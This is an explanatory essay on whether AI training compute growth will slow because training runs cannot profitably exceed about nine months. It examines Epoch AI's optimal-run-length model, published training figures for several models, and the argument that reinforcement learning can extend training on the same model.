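# Will AI training compute stop growing because training runs cannot get longer?

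## What a training run is and what sets its compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the leading language models it has grown about fivefold a year, partly because developers use more and better chips and partly because they train each model for longer. Whether training runs can keep getting longer is disputed. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the leading models to reach that length around 2027. Compute would then grow more slowly unless something else compensated. One reply is that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, can keep the same model in training for longer. Another is that developers can use more chips instead of training for more months, a possibility Epoch AI itself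 raises.

### Chips, speed and time

A training run is a very long calculation that many chips carry out together. Its size is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed used × run length

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Peak speed is the number of FLOP a chip can do per second when nothing slows it down. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so the third factor is the share of peak speed actually used. Run length is the calendar time from start to finish. The equation is true by definition, because the share used is whatever makes the two sides equal. Any growth in compute therefore has to come from at least one of the four factors.

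Few developers publish enough to fill in all four. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents behind 41 releases of models with downloadable weights against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. Only two releases met the criterion for the compute of the final training run, and only two met the criterion for the duration of development. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, is still a good example to work through because its developer, Meta, published most of the numbers in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

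Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, gives it a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. (In a coarser 8-bit format the peak doubles, so this factor depends on how a developer trains as well as on the chip.) With all 16,384 chips at work, Meta measured about 400 trillion FLOP per second on each, or 41% of the peak by its own reckoning. The whole cluster therefore did

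16,384 × 4.0 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

The main stage of training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed above, that takes 5.8 million seconds, or about 67 days. Meta also reported that over 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so interruptions would stretch the 67 days to 75 at most. The true figure may be somewhat higher if Meta did part of the work on 8,192 chips, a set-up that also appears in its report. The 54-day period in the report is the window over which Meta counted hardware failures, not the length of the run. At the same speed, 54 days would yield about four fifths of the total.

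Another way to estimate the total is to use the common rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so this method also gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

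Outsiders can use the rule to estimate a run's compute without knowing how many chips it used, but they need the chip count to work out how long it lasted. The largest model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed Meta got from each chip, that training would take 17 days on 16,384 H100s, or four and a half months on 2,048.

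The Korean company SK Telecom did this calculation in the opposite direction. According to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its engineers started with about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips, calculated how many FLOP that allowed, and designed the model to fit. They had about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text but trained on 8.2 trillion because they lacked the compute and time for more. The rule of six gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this run, about 23 times less than for Llama 3.1 405B, although the two runs lasted about equally long. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of chips. Meta had 32 times as many, though each of SK Telecom's newer chips did about 30% more work per second.

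So run length is something a developer can choose in advance, and the dispute is about what a sensible developer would choose.

### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

The main stage in these examples is pre-training. Developers feed the model a very large collection of text, compare its prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and adjust the parameters to make the right token a little more likely. They usually measure progress by the pre-training loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pre-training is rarely uniform. SK Telecom began with 6.4 trillion tokens of general material, then used 1.4 trillion tokens of harder and more carefully filtered text, and used the remaining tokens to train the model to handle long documents.

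Pretraining produces the base model, which holds most of the knowledge the finished product will have but only continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers call all later training post-training. It normally begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One round of attempts, scoring and adjustment is an RL step. The attempts are the slow part because the model must generate them token by token before they can be scored. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that generation dominated both the elapsed time and the energy use in the training of the Olmo 3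 models. An RL run can therefore take a long time relative to the number of operations it performs.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta repeated a cycle of fine-tuning and learning from preferred answers six times. It chose this simpler method because, it said, more complex RL algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. By 2026, both SK Telecom and DeepSeek were using RL as a regular stage. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, by fine-tuning and then RL. It then trains a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Specialists that don't depend on each other can train at the same time, so a developer can add RL compute this way without adding months to the training run.

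At any point along this path a developer can save a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands. Developers usually do this to protect against failures. Meta's run was interrupted 466 times in those 54 days, and checkpoints limited each loss to the work done since the last save. A developer can also release a checkpoint or train it further. For *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, AIML-TUDA took a finished model that another organisation had published and trained it for about 1,850 more RL steps, roughly one extra pass over the same set of problems, without any new pre-training. The idea that RL can prolong training depends on being able to resume training from an existing model.

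### Three meanings of "training time"

When a model can go back into training after its release, there is more than one way to measure how long it trained. The Olmo 3 models are a good example because their developer, the non-profit institute Ai2, published an unusually full training calendar. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the figures for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Pre-training Olmo 3 took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 H100 chips. Post-training took about nine more, including five for the final RL runs, so 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first reasoning model. Ai2 then resumed its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The two releases came on 20 November and 12 December 2025, according to Ai2's launch announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025).

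| Quantity | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|
| Length of the pre-training run | about 47 days |
| Total time in all stages | about 77 days |
| Time since the previous release | 22 days |

"Training time" can reasonably mean the length of a pre-training run, the total time a model spends in training, or the time between releases, and each can change without the others. A limit on the length of pre-training runs would not by itself stop a developer from training a model with reinforcement learning for another year. A developer that releases a model every month may train each one for much longer than a month, either by reusing an old base model or by overlapping its runs. Long gaps between releases aren't good evidence of long runs either, since a developer may hold back a finished model for testing or a launch date. Because people use "training" for all of these, they can easily answer a claim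 about pre-training runs with a fact about release dates that doesn't address it.

When a model is trained in several stages, the identity has to be applied to each stage separately, using that stage's chip count and share of peak speed, and only the resulting FLOP can be added together. A month of RL on a small part of the cluster makes training much longer but adds little compute. Olmo 3's 21 extra days of RL, for example, were nearly half as long as the 44.5-day main phase of its pre-training, but they used about 4,700 chip-days, less than an eighth of the main phase's roughly 40,700.

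### Growth rates and what a stall would do

People usually state growth in compute as a yearly factor, such as "fivefold a year". Because compute is a product, the growth factors of its parts multiply. If the number of chips doubles in a year and run length grows 1.4-fold, with speeds unchanged, compute grows 2.8-fold.

Calculations that treat time as continuous, such as finding the best moment to start a run, are easier with the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, called the continuous rate. A quantity that triples every year has a continuous rate of ln 3 = 1.10 a year, so after *t* years it has grown by a factor of e^(1.10*t*), which is 1.73 after six months and 3 after one year. When two factors are multiplied, their continuous rates add. Dividing ln 2 = 0.69 by the continuous rate gives the doubling time in years.

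The table converts the main growth figures. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance as methods improve. Hardware price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of chips buys. Epoch AI estimated the factors for these two and for run length. The factor for new chips comes from an October 2026 entry in its *AI scaling*.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Continuous rate (per year) | Doubling time |
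|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 5 | 1.61 | 5 months |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 | 1.10 | 8 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Run length | 1.4 | 0.34 | 25 months |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.35 | 0.30 | 28 months |

A doubling time can also be converted into a yearly growth factor. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year.

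If run length stopped growing and everything else carried on as before, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of fivefold. That is still very fast, but the difference compounds. After three years, compute would have grown about 46-fold instead of 125-fold, and developers would need about 3.8 years to reach 125-fold growth.

The 3.6 is only as reliable as its inputs, which are rough. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put past growth at 4.5-fold a year and guessed that future growth would be about 3.5-fold, in part because its author did not expect runs to keep getting longer. Dividing 4.5 by the yearly growth in run length would give 3.2, but the 3.5 comes from multiplying growth in spending (2.6-fold) by growth in computing per dollar (1.35-fold).

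There is a larger discrepancy in the share of past compute growth that longer runs explain. The continuous growth rate of run length, 0.34, is about a fifth of the rate for compute, 1.61. Epoch AI puts the share at about a third, but it counts from 2018, whereas its trend of 1.4-fold annual growth in run length starts in 2020. If a third were right for the coming years, a stall in run length would slow compute growth more, to 2.9-fold a year, or 25-fold over three years. A fifth seems the better guide because it rests on the more recent trend.

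Both versions assume that the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed in use keep changing at their old pace. To stay on the fivefold trend with runs of constant length, developers would need the product of those three to grow fivefold each year instead of the current 3.6-fold.

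## The argument that runs cannot get much longer

A developer who starts a training run today mostly commits to today's chips and methods. A rival who starts three months later has better chips and methods, but three months less to train before any given date. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) expresses this trade-off as a short calculation, and Epoch AI's limit of about nine months comes from an updated version. The mathematics is easy, but deciding which growth rates to include and how large they are is much harder.

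### The trade-off between waiting and training

Suppose a developer needs a finished model in twelve months and has a fixed sum to spend on chips, and that chips and methods together improve fourfold a year. One unit is a month of training at today's efficiency. If the developer starts at once, it gets 12 units. If it waits three months, it has nine months left, but each is worth 4^(1/4) = 1.41 units, for a total of 12.7. Waiting six months gives 6 × 2 = 12 units again, and waiting nine months gives only 8.5. The developer gets the most training by waiting a little over three months.

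To put this generally, let *T* be the deadline, *S* the start and *g* the continuous rate at which efficiency improves. What the developer wants is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. It is proportional to

e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

where the first factor is the efficiency available at the start and the second is the time left for training. Differentiating with respect to *S* gives e^(*gS*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1]. As long as the bracket is positive, waiting a little longer pays. It reaches zero when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the optimal run length is

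*L* = 1/*g*

Postponing the start by a day makes the whole run more productive by a fraction *g*, but shortens it by a fraction 1/*L*, where *L* is the length of the run in days. The gain and the loss balance when *g* = 1/*L*, so the balancing length depends only on the growth rate, not on the deadline, the size of the budget or the quality of today's chips. At fourfold growth a year, *g* is ln 4 = 1.39 per year, so *L* is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

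*g* is the sum of the continuous growth rates of everything the developer has to fix at the start of the run. If it buys all its chips on the first day, *g* includes the growth rate of hardware price-performance. If it also spends all its money that day, and budgets grow every year, *g* includes the growth rate of spending, because a later start means a bigger budget. If it can't change its training method during the run, *g* includes the rate of algorithmic progress. Each rate added to *g* makes the optimal run shorter.

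### The scenarios of 2022

Sevilla and colleagues used three continuous annual growth rates. Hardware price-performance had been doubling every 2.46 years, a rate of 0.281. Total training compute had been growing at 1.31, and they attributed the remaining 1.03 to growth in spending. Some of that 1.03 came from longer runs, but they believed this part was small enough to ignore. For improvements in methods, they used a 2020 measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found that efficiency in computer vision had improved 44-fold over seven years, a rate of 0.541.

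| What improves while the developer waits | Can chips join mid-run? | Optimal run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | no | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | no | 1.2 years |
| Chips, budgets and methods | yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | no | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and methods | no | 6.5 months |

The 3.6 years in the top row is 1/0.281. It assumes that the budget is the same whenever the developer starts and that methods never improve, so it is the case most favorable to long runs. Adding algorithmic progress shortens the optimum to 1/(0.281 + 0.541) years, or 14.6 months. Adding growing budgets instead of algorithmic progress gives 9.1 months, because a developer that must spend everything on the first day has a strong reason to wait until it can raise more. With all three, the rates add to 1.85 and the optimum is 6.5 months.

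These figures have changed since 2022, and quotations of the report do not always match its table. A correction in September 2022 changed the figure for chips and budgets, and another in June 2023 changed the figure for all three factors, which had been about 2.5 months. Epoch AI added the 10.2-month case in May 2026. The report's text still contains some of the old numbers, including a range of "2.5 months and 3.6 years", and its headline claim that runs will last less than 14 to 15 months corresponds to the 1.2-year row. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, gives an intermediate version of the figure for chips and methods, 9.96 months, using a newer estimate that methods improve about 2.5-fold a year.

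### The 2025 update

In July 2025 Epoch AI went back to the chips-and-methods scenario with its newer rates, threefold a year for methods (a continuous rate of 1.10) and 1.35-fold for chips (0.30). That gives

*L* = 1/(1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

The "about nine months" figure comes from this. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months after allowing for uncertainty in both rates.

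Nearly all of the fall from 14.6 months comes from faster algorithmic progress, whose rate doubled from 0.54 to 1.10 while the hardware rate barely moved. Sevilla and colleagues had called algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that their figure was too low. Algorithmic progress now makes up almost four fifths of *g*, so the hardware rate matters less than one might expect in an argument about waiting for better chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds faster hardware improvement, 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but using that figure instead of 1.35 shortens the optimum only to 8.0 months.

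The update leaves out growing budgets but keeps hardware progress, and the reasoning for this, though natural, is incomplete. Epoch AI leaves out budgets because developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run already in progress. A developer expecting more money next quarter can therefore start now and spend the money when it comes. Epoch AI keeps hardware progress because buyers could always get better chips by waiting.

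### When new chips join a run in progress

In their 2022 report, Sevilla and colleagues had already analyzed the case where chips can join mid-run and methods don't improve. Total compute is then the work done by the starting cluster plus the work done by each later chip from the day it arrives. They found that growth in spending no longer affects the optimal run length, which returns to 1/0.281 years, or about 3.6 years. A developer can spend next quarter's money on next quarter's chips whether or not the run has begun, so starting early loses none of the benefit of a growing budget.

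It would be easy to assume that spending also cancels when methods do improve. The case added in May 2026, which Epoch AI credits to Sebastian DeLorenzo, shows that it doesn't. Write *a* for the continuous rate of algorithmic progress, *h* for hardware price-performance and *b* for the growth of budgets. If chips can join at any time but the method stays as it was on the first day, the optimal run length satisfies

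(1 + *a*/(*h* + *b*)) × *hL* + (*ab*/(*h* + *b*)²) × (e^((*h* + *b*)*L*) − 1) = 1

*L* has no algebraic formula and must be solved for numerically. With the 2022 rates, it is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months when budgets are left out of the calculation.

The 2025 rates can go into the same equation, which also needs a rate for budgets. Dividing the fivefold yearly growth of training compute by 1.4 for longer runs and by 1.35 for cheaper computing leaves about 2.6-fold for spending, a continuous rate of 0.96. The equation becomes

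0.563*L* + 0.666 × (e^(1.256*L*) − 1) = 1

and its solution is *L* ≈ 0.563 years, or about 6.8 months. This is a fresh calculation from Epoch AI's equation and rates, not a figure of Epoch AI's. It falls between the 8.6 months of the 2025 update and the 5.1 months that the same rates give when no chips can join and the developer must spend everything on the first day.

Growing budgets still shorten the run because the method chosen on the first day applies to every chip that joins later. Starting a day later loses a day's work by the starting cluster, though the starting money then buys slightly better chips, which makes up part of the loss. In return, the whole run uses a slightly better method, including on chips that arrive months later. Those later chips arrive on the same date either way, so they add to the benefit of waiting but not to the loss. They do about a quarter of the work in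 a 6.8-month run. If budgets don't grow, no chips join later, and the equation reduces to *L* = 1/(*a* + *h*), which gives Epoch AI's 8.6 months.

The equation assumes that every new chip goes to a single training run. A developer that gives most of its new chips to customers or other experiments is closer to the constant-cluster case. So 6.8 and 8.6 months are better treated as two ends of a range than as competing estimates.

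### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress contributes most to *g*, so the limit is uncertain because estimates of that progress vary widely. The table shows what some of them imply. The right-hand column applies the May 2026 equation with the 2025 rates for chips and spending.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Optimum, budgets left out | Optimum, chips joining mid-run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12.1 months | 9.0 months |
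| 2.23-fold | 10.9 months | 8.2 months |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 6-fold | 5.7 months | 4.8 months |
| 10-fold | 4.6 months | 4.0 months |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives some support for the threefold rate by comparing estimates made in different ways. One is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, for which the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold progress a year. Another is based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of hard science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, this estimate is 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The two agree well, but the first comes from earlier work by Epoch AI's own researchers, so only the price-based estimate is independent evidence for the threefold rate.

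Higher estimates come from recent models and broader measures of capability. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold a year. As a check, the paper also looks for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier with less compute. The median from those pairs is about tenfold a year, but single pairs range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the approach quite unreliable. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2022 report, also estimates about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

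Ho's tenfold figure needs adjusting before it goes into the model, however. Only improvements that a developer must adopt on the first day of a run give it a reason to delay starting. Ho's figure also covers post-training, and a developer can choose those methods after pre-training has finished. Ho attributes much of the gain to better data, which a developer can sometimes introduce partway through, as SK Telecom did when it moved A.X K2 on to harder and more carefully filtered text.

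Waiting may also gain less than the yearly averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses small training experiments with old and new methods to estimate how much each change contributed to past progress. At 2023 compute levels, it attributes 72% of the gain (measured in logarithms) to one change, replacing an older network design called the LSTM with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The transformer's advantage also grows with the size of the run, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at thirty times as much compute.

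If that is right, some of the apparent yearly progress in methods comes from using known methods in bigger runs. A developer doesn't gain that part by waiting three months, since it already has the transformer. Ho calculates from the paper that methods improve 2.23-fold a year for runs of about 10²³ FLOP, which would put the optimal run length near 11 months, ignoring budgets. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and leading models now use far more than 10²³ FLOP.

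Newer evidence, however, suggests that algorithmic progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. These figures don't directly give a rate of algorithmic progress, because loss also depends on compute and data, and they cover only one company's models and one kind of text. But Epoch AI's figures show no comparable jump in the growth of compute, so better methods are probably part of the explanation. If they are, a threefold rate is now too low for at least one leading developer, and its optimal run is shorter than 8.6 months.

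### How much a longer run costs

Passing the optimum is not like hitting a wall. Dividing the effective compute of a run of any length by the most the developer could have had gives a simple expression,

relative effective compute = *x* × e^(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the run length divided by the optimum. The curve is flat near its top.

| Run length relative to the optimum | Length if the optimum is 8.6 months | Relative effective compute |
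|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 months | 53% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 months | 82% |
| 0.75 | 6.4 months | 96% |
| 1 | 8.6 months | 100% |
| 1.5 | 12.9 months | 91% |
| 2 | 17.2 months | 74% |
| 3 | 25.7 months | 41% |

A run of half the optimal length therefore loses 18% of effective compute, and one of twice the optimal length loses 26%. Methods that improve threefold a year make up that 26% loss in about three and a half months. Any run of about 5.2 to 13.1 months stays within 10% of the maximum. A developer with some other reason to train for a year, such as a shortage of chips, loses only 6%. A two-year run loses more than half.

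If chips join mid-run, the curve is similar near its peak but falls more steeply after it. A developer whose true optimum is 6.8 months loses only about 3% by training for 8.6 months, so the difference between those two figures hardly matters in practice. The same developer would lose 17% by training for a year.

Because the curve is flat near its top, developers get most of the benefit of longer runs well before reaching the optimal length. Doubling a run from 4.3 to 8.6 months raises effective compute by only 21% for a fixed deadline, because the developer has to start earlier, with older chips and methods.

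Doubling a run from 8.6 to 17.2 months, with the same deadline and budget, gives 61% more raw training compute (FLOP) but a worse model. If FLOP were the goal, only the rate of hardware improvement would matter, and runs could keep getting longer until they reached about 3.3 years. The argument instead predicts that developers will choose shorter runs, even though longer ones would give them more FLOP. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, but that slowdown would overstate how much developers had lost.

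### Objections to the assumptions

Real developers seldom work to a fixed deadline. They are often willing to wait for a better model, and a model of their behaviour that begins with a date *T* looks artificial. But the deadline turns out not to matter much. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, found the same rule in December 1999 without one. They were astronomers at the University of Arizona, and they asked when to buy a computer in order to finish a calculation of a given size as early as possible. (A footnote says that the paper took two days to write.) If the job would take *N* months on today's machines and the developer waits *s* months, it finishes after

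*s* + *N* × e^(−*gs*)

months. This is smallest when the remaining calculation, *N* × e^(−*gs*), takes exactly 1/*g*. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which gives 26 months. A job that would take 41.2 months if started at once finishes 3.25 months sooner if its owner first does nothing for a year. Jobs shorter than 26 months should start immediately, so 1/*g* is the longest run that anyone in a hurry should undertake.

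With Epoch AI's 2025 rates, a training run that would take 24 months if started today finishes 6.6 months sooner if the developer waits almost nine months and then trains for 8.6 months. For a 12-month run, waiting saves about two weeks, so here too a somewhat overlong run loses little time.

Sevilla and colleagues' own reply about deadlines is based on competition. Many developers start runs at different times, and in any quarter the most compute-intensive new model will come from whichever started closest to the optimal length. Those that train for much longer or shorter fall behind, whether or not anyone plans around the formula. This argument is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that developers are otherwise equal. A developer whose run is twice the optimal length can make up the lost 26% with a 36% bigger budget, and at 2.6-fold growth a year budgets rise by that much in about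 four months. Competition would therefore eliminate three-year runs but have little effect on 12-month runs.

Developers also care about things that the model leaves out. In a reply to the critique, a member of Epoch AI wrote that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* points out that a developer that wants to release sooner will always choose a shorter run than the formula gives, so the formula can still give an upper bound even if it is wrong about developers' motives. The Epoch AI member stood by a bound of roughly a year, as long as chips and methods keep improving at recent rates.

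Renting chips changes the calculation the most. A developer that rents pays by the chip-hour, so its budget buys the same number of chip-hours over one month or ten. Training time then drops out of the formula, leaving only the efficiency at the start of the run, which is always higher for a run that starts later. The best plan would be to wait until the last moment and rent an enormous number of chips for a very short run. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to a renter that needs only a small part of the available capacity.

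The largest runs need far more than a small part. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. A run that would fill it for 8.6 months would need 37 such data centres to finish in one week. Chips also spend more time waiting for data from each other when more of them share a run. The simulations in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) suggest that a three-month run begins to waste a significant part of its chips' speed above about 10²⁸ FLOP, some 260 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. A shorter run would have this problem at a lower level of compute. So renters of modest size should train for less time than the model recommends, while the largest developers can't shorten their runs much by renting. Renting gives neither group a reason to train for longer than 1/*g*.

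A related complaint in the critique is that the model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run, as if they were worthless afterward. In reality, the developer uses them for its next AI model or rents them out. Buying chips a few weeks before a deadline is therefore much less wasteful than the model implies, which again points to shorter runs.

The same fact can also point to longer ones. A developer that already owns its chips isn't waiting to buy any, so it has no reason to count hardware progress in *g*. Its methods still age. For a developer with a constant stock of chips, the optimum becomes 1/1.10 years, or 10.9 months. If the stock grows at the pace of spending and price-performance together, about 3.5-fold a year, starting later costs less, because the early months are those with the fewest chips. The optimum is then

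ln(1 + *f*/*a*)/*f*

where *f* is the continuous growth rate of the stock, here 1.26. That gives 7.3 months. This variant is not one of Epoch AI's, and it treats the developer's chips as free for as long as the run wants them. Charging for the other work they could do would shorten the run further. Even on these favourable terms the optimum stays below a year, because the method alone is enough to limit it.

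Hardware doesn't improve smoothly either. The critique points out that new generations of chips arrive every one to two years, so most developers could delay a run by its whole length without getting better chips. In Epoch AI's data on chip purchases, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation took over most new spending. With algorithmic progress at threefold a year, the formula gives an optimal run length of 10.4 months for the slow period and 6.7 months for the fast one. This roughly matches what Sevilla and colleagues expected, which was that jumps would move the optimum by a few months without changing the general conclusion.

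When a developer knows that a better chip is coming, it can compare starting now with waiting directly, without the formula. At the end of 2025, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, offered about 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. A developer that could get H100s immediately and had nine months until its deadline would have done better to wait for GB300s if they were due within about five months, because four months on GB300s would have provided more compute for the same money than nine months on H100s. If the GB300s were due in six months, starting immediately would have been better. If a developer can add chips during a run, the choice matters less because it affects only the money spent at the start.

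Sudden improvements in methods are a bigger problem for planning. Methods account for most of *g*, and nobody announces the next improvement in advance the way NVIDIA announces a chip. Sevilla and colleagues borrow the idea from investment theory that it is unwise to commit capital to long projects when the future is uncertain. A developer that abandons a run for a better method after two months loses little, but after ten months it loses most of a year of training, unless it can apply the new method to the partly trained model.

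## The argument that reinforcement learning can extend training on the same model

The nine-month limit rests on the assumption that a developer cannot change its method after training begins. That is nearly true of pre-training. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers can change the tasks, the scoring and the learning algorithm while training the same model, so an older run falls behind newer ones more slowly. This is the main argument for longer training, although the people who expect longer RL runs have mostly not made it in these terms.

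### The forecast of longer RL runs

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a mid-2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that developers will very likely start fewer pre-training runs and make the RL runs that follow them longer. Partway through an RL run, a developer can take a checkpoint, train it further on preferences and safety, and release it. Lambert described this as "making model releases more frequent and training runs longer", and expected the whole industry to work this way for the next few years.

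From the outside, such a model seems to learn continually. Lambert distinguishes this from true continual learning, in which a model would update itself from its own experience in use. He thinks that would take an unpredictable scientific breakthrough. Longer RL runs only require developers to do more of what they already do.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account in his review of 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Karpathy wrote that models stayed about the same size and had "a lot longer RL runs" because RL gave a lot of capability per dollar. He says a program that checks answers is hard to fool, so developers can train against it for much longer than they could with earlier kinds of post-training.

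Nobody seems to have argued the case at length. Lambert's forecast is a few paragraphs in an essay mostly about other things, and it doesn't mention the nine-month limit. Neither he nor Karpathy says how many months a long RL run lasts. RL runs were very short at first, so they could become many times longer and still take only a few weeks, like the 21 extra days of Olmo 3.1.

An older version of the argument, about training in general, appeared in the online discussion of the 2022 report by Sevilla and colleagues. One commenter pointed out that developers already save checkpoints and can resume from them "even across algorithmic improvements in the learning method". Another replied that it depends on what improves. If progress comes mainly from better data and chips change little, a developer could keep upgrading one model indefinitely. Starting afresh might save a third of the compute,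 which wouldn't justify retraining until a better architecture came along. But if new chips work better with models built differently, further training of the old one is wasted. Reinforcement learning fits the first case fairly well, since much of what improves is the supply of tasks and ways to score them.

### Changing the method during a run

An RL run is easier to adjust partway through than a pre-training run, because the model generates new attempts at every step and the developer can change which tasks it attempts next.

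*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA repeatedly extended reinforcement learning on a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. The training took about 16,000 chip-hours on 32 H100s, or roughly three weeks. It began with mathematics, coding, science and logic puzzles. Towards the end of the first stage, scores on held-out problems got worse. Part of the trouble with long runs came from a penalty that keeps the model close to a frozen reference copy of itself. The penalty stabilizes training, but it can come to dominate as the model changes, leaving little room for further learning. NVIDIA replaced the reference with a recent snapshot and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates, and the scores began to rise again.

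The researchers later added tasks about following instructions, then a penalty for answers that failed to stop. When progress stalled again, they doubled the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 32 and reset the reference twice more, and the model resumed improving. Near the end, they doubled the maximum length of an answer. So the changes helped keep the long run productive, although a fresh run with the final recipe might have reached the same level with less compute.

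The Olmo extensions are weaker evidence on this point. *Olmo 3* describes Ai2's extra RL as more passes over the same tasks, and AIML-TUDA states that it did not change the recipe, so neither extension shows that a model can benefit from better methods when its training resumes.

### What this does to the optimal run length

A small change to the basic formula shows how much mid-run changes could matter. Let φ be the share of algorithmic progress that a developer can adopt during a run, and let *g_H* and *g_S* be the continuous rates of hardware and algorithmic progress (*h* and *a* in the earlier equations). Only the part of algorithmic progress that the run can't adopt gives a reason to wait, so

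*L* = 1/(*g_H* + (1 − φ) × *g_S*)

This is only an illustration, and neither Lambert nor Epoch AI has proposed it. It is also generous to long runs, because a method adopted in month ten counts as much as if the developer had used it since month one. That can be roughly right for new tasks, since a model can learn a skill late and still have it at release. It is wrong for a change that only makes training faster, which can't speed up the months already spent. If adopted methods help only the training that comes after them, the optimum is

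*L* = ln(1 + φ*g_S*/*k*)/(φ*g_S*), with *k* = *g_H* + (1 − φ)*g_S*

The table uses Epoch AI's 2025 rates, 0.30 for hardware and 1.10 for algorithms.

| Share of progress adopted mid-run (φ) | Optimum, simple formula | Optimum if new methods help only later training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 0.25 | 10.7 months | 9.6 months |
| 0.5 | 14.1 months | 10.9 months |
| 0.75 | 20.9 months | 13.0 months |
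| 1 | 40.0 months | 16.8 months |

In the simple formula, going from no adoption to half adds less than six months, while going from half to full adds more than two years. The stricter version has no such jump, because a developer that starts very early spends its first months using poor methods, and those months add little even if it upgrades later.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that runs will reach the limit in May 2027. If run length kept growing 1.4-fold a year, adopting half of all new methods mid-run would postpone that date by eight to eighteen months, and adopting all of them would postpone it by two to four and a half years.

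The case is strongest for a developer that already owns its chips and so has no reason to wait for better ones. Removing *g_H* raises the optimal run length at half adoption to 21.8 months in the simple formula and 15.1 months in the stricter one. At full adoption, neither formula limits the run's length, because the developer gains nothing by waiting. It would then make sense to continue one run indefinitely and release models along the way, much as Lambert describes.

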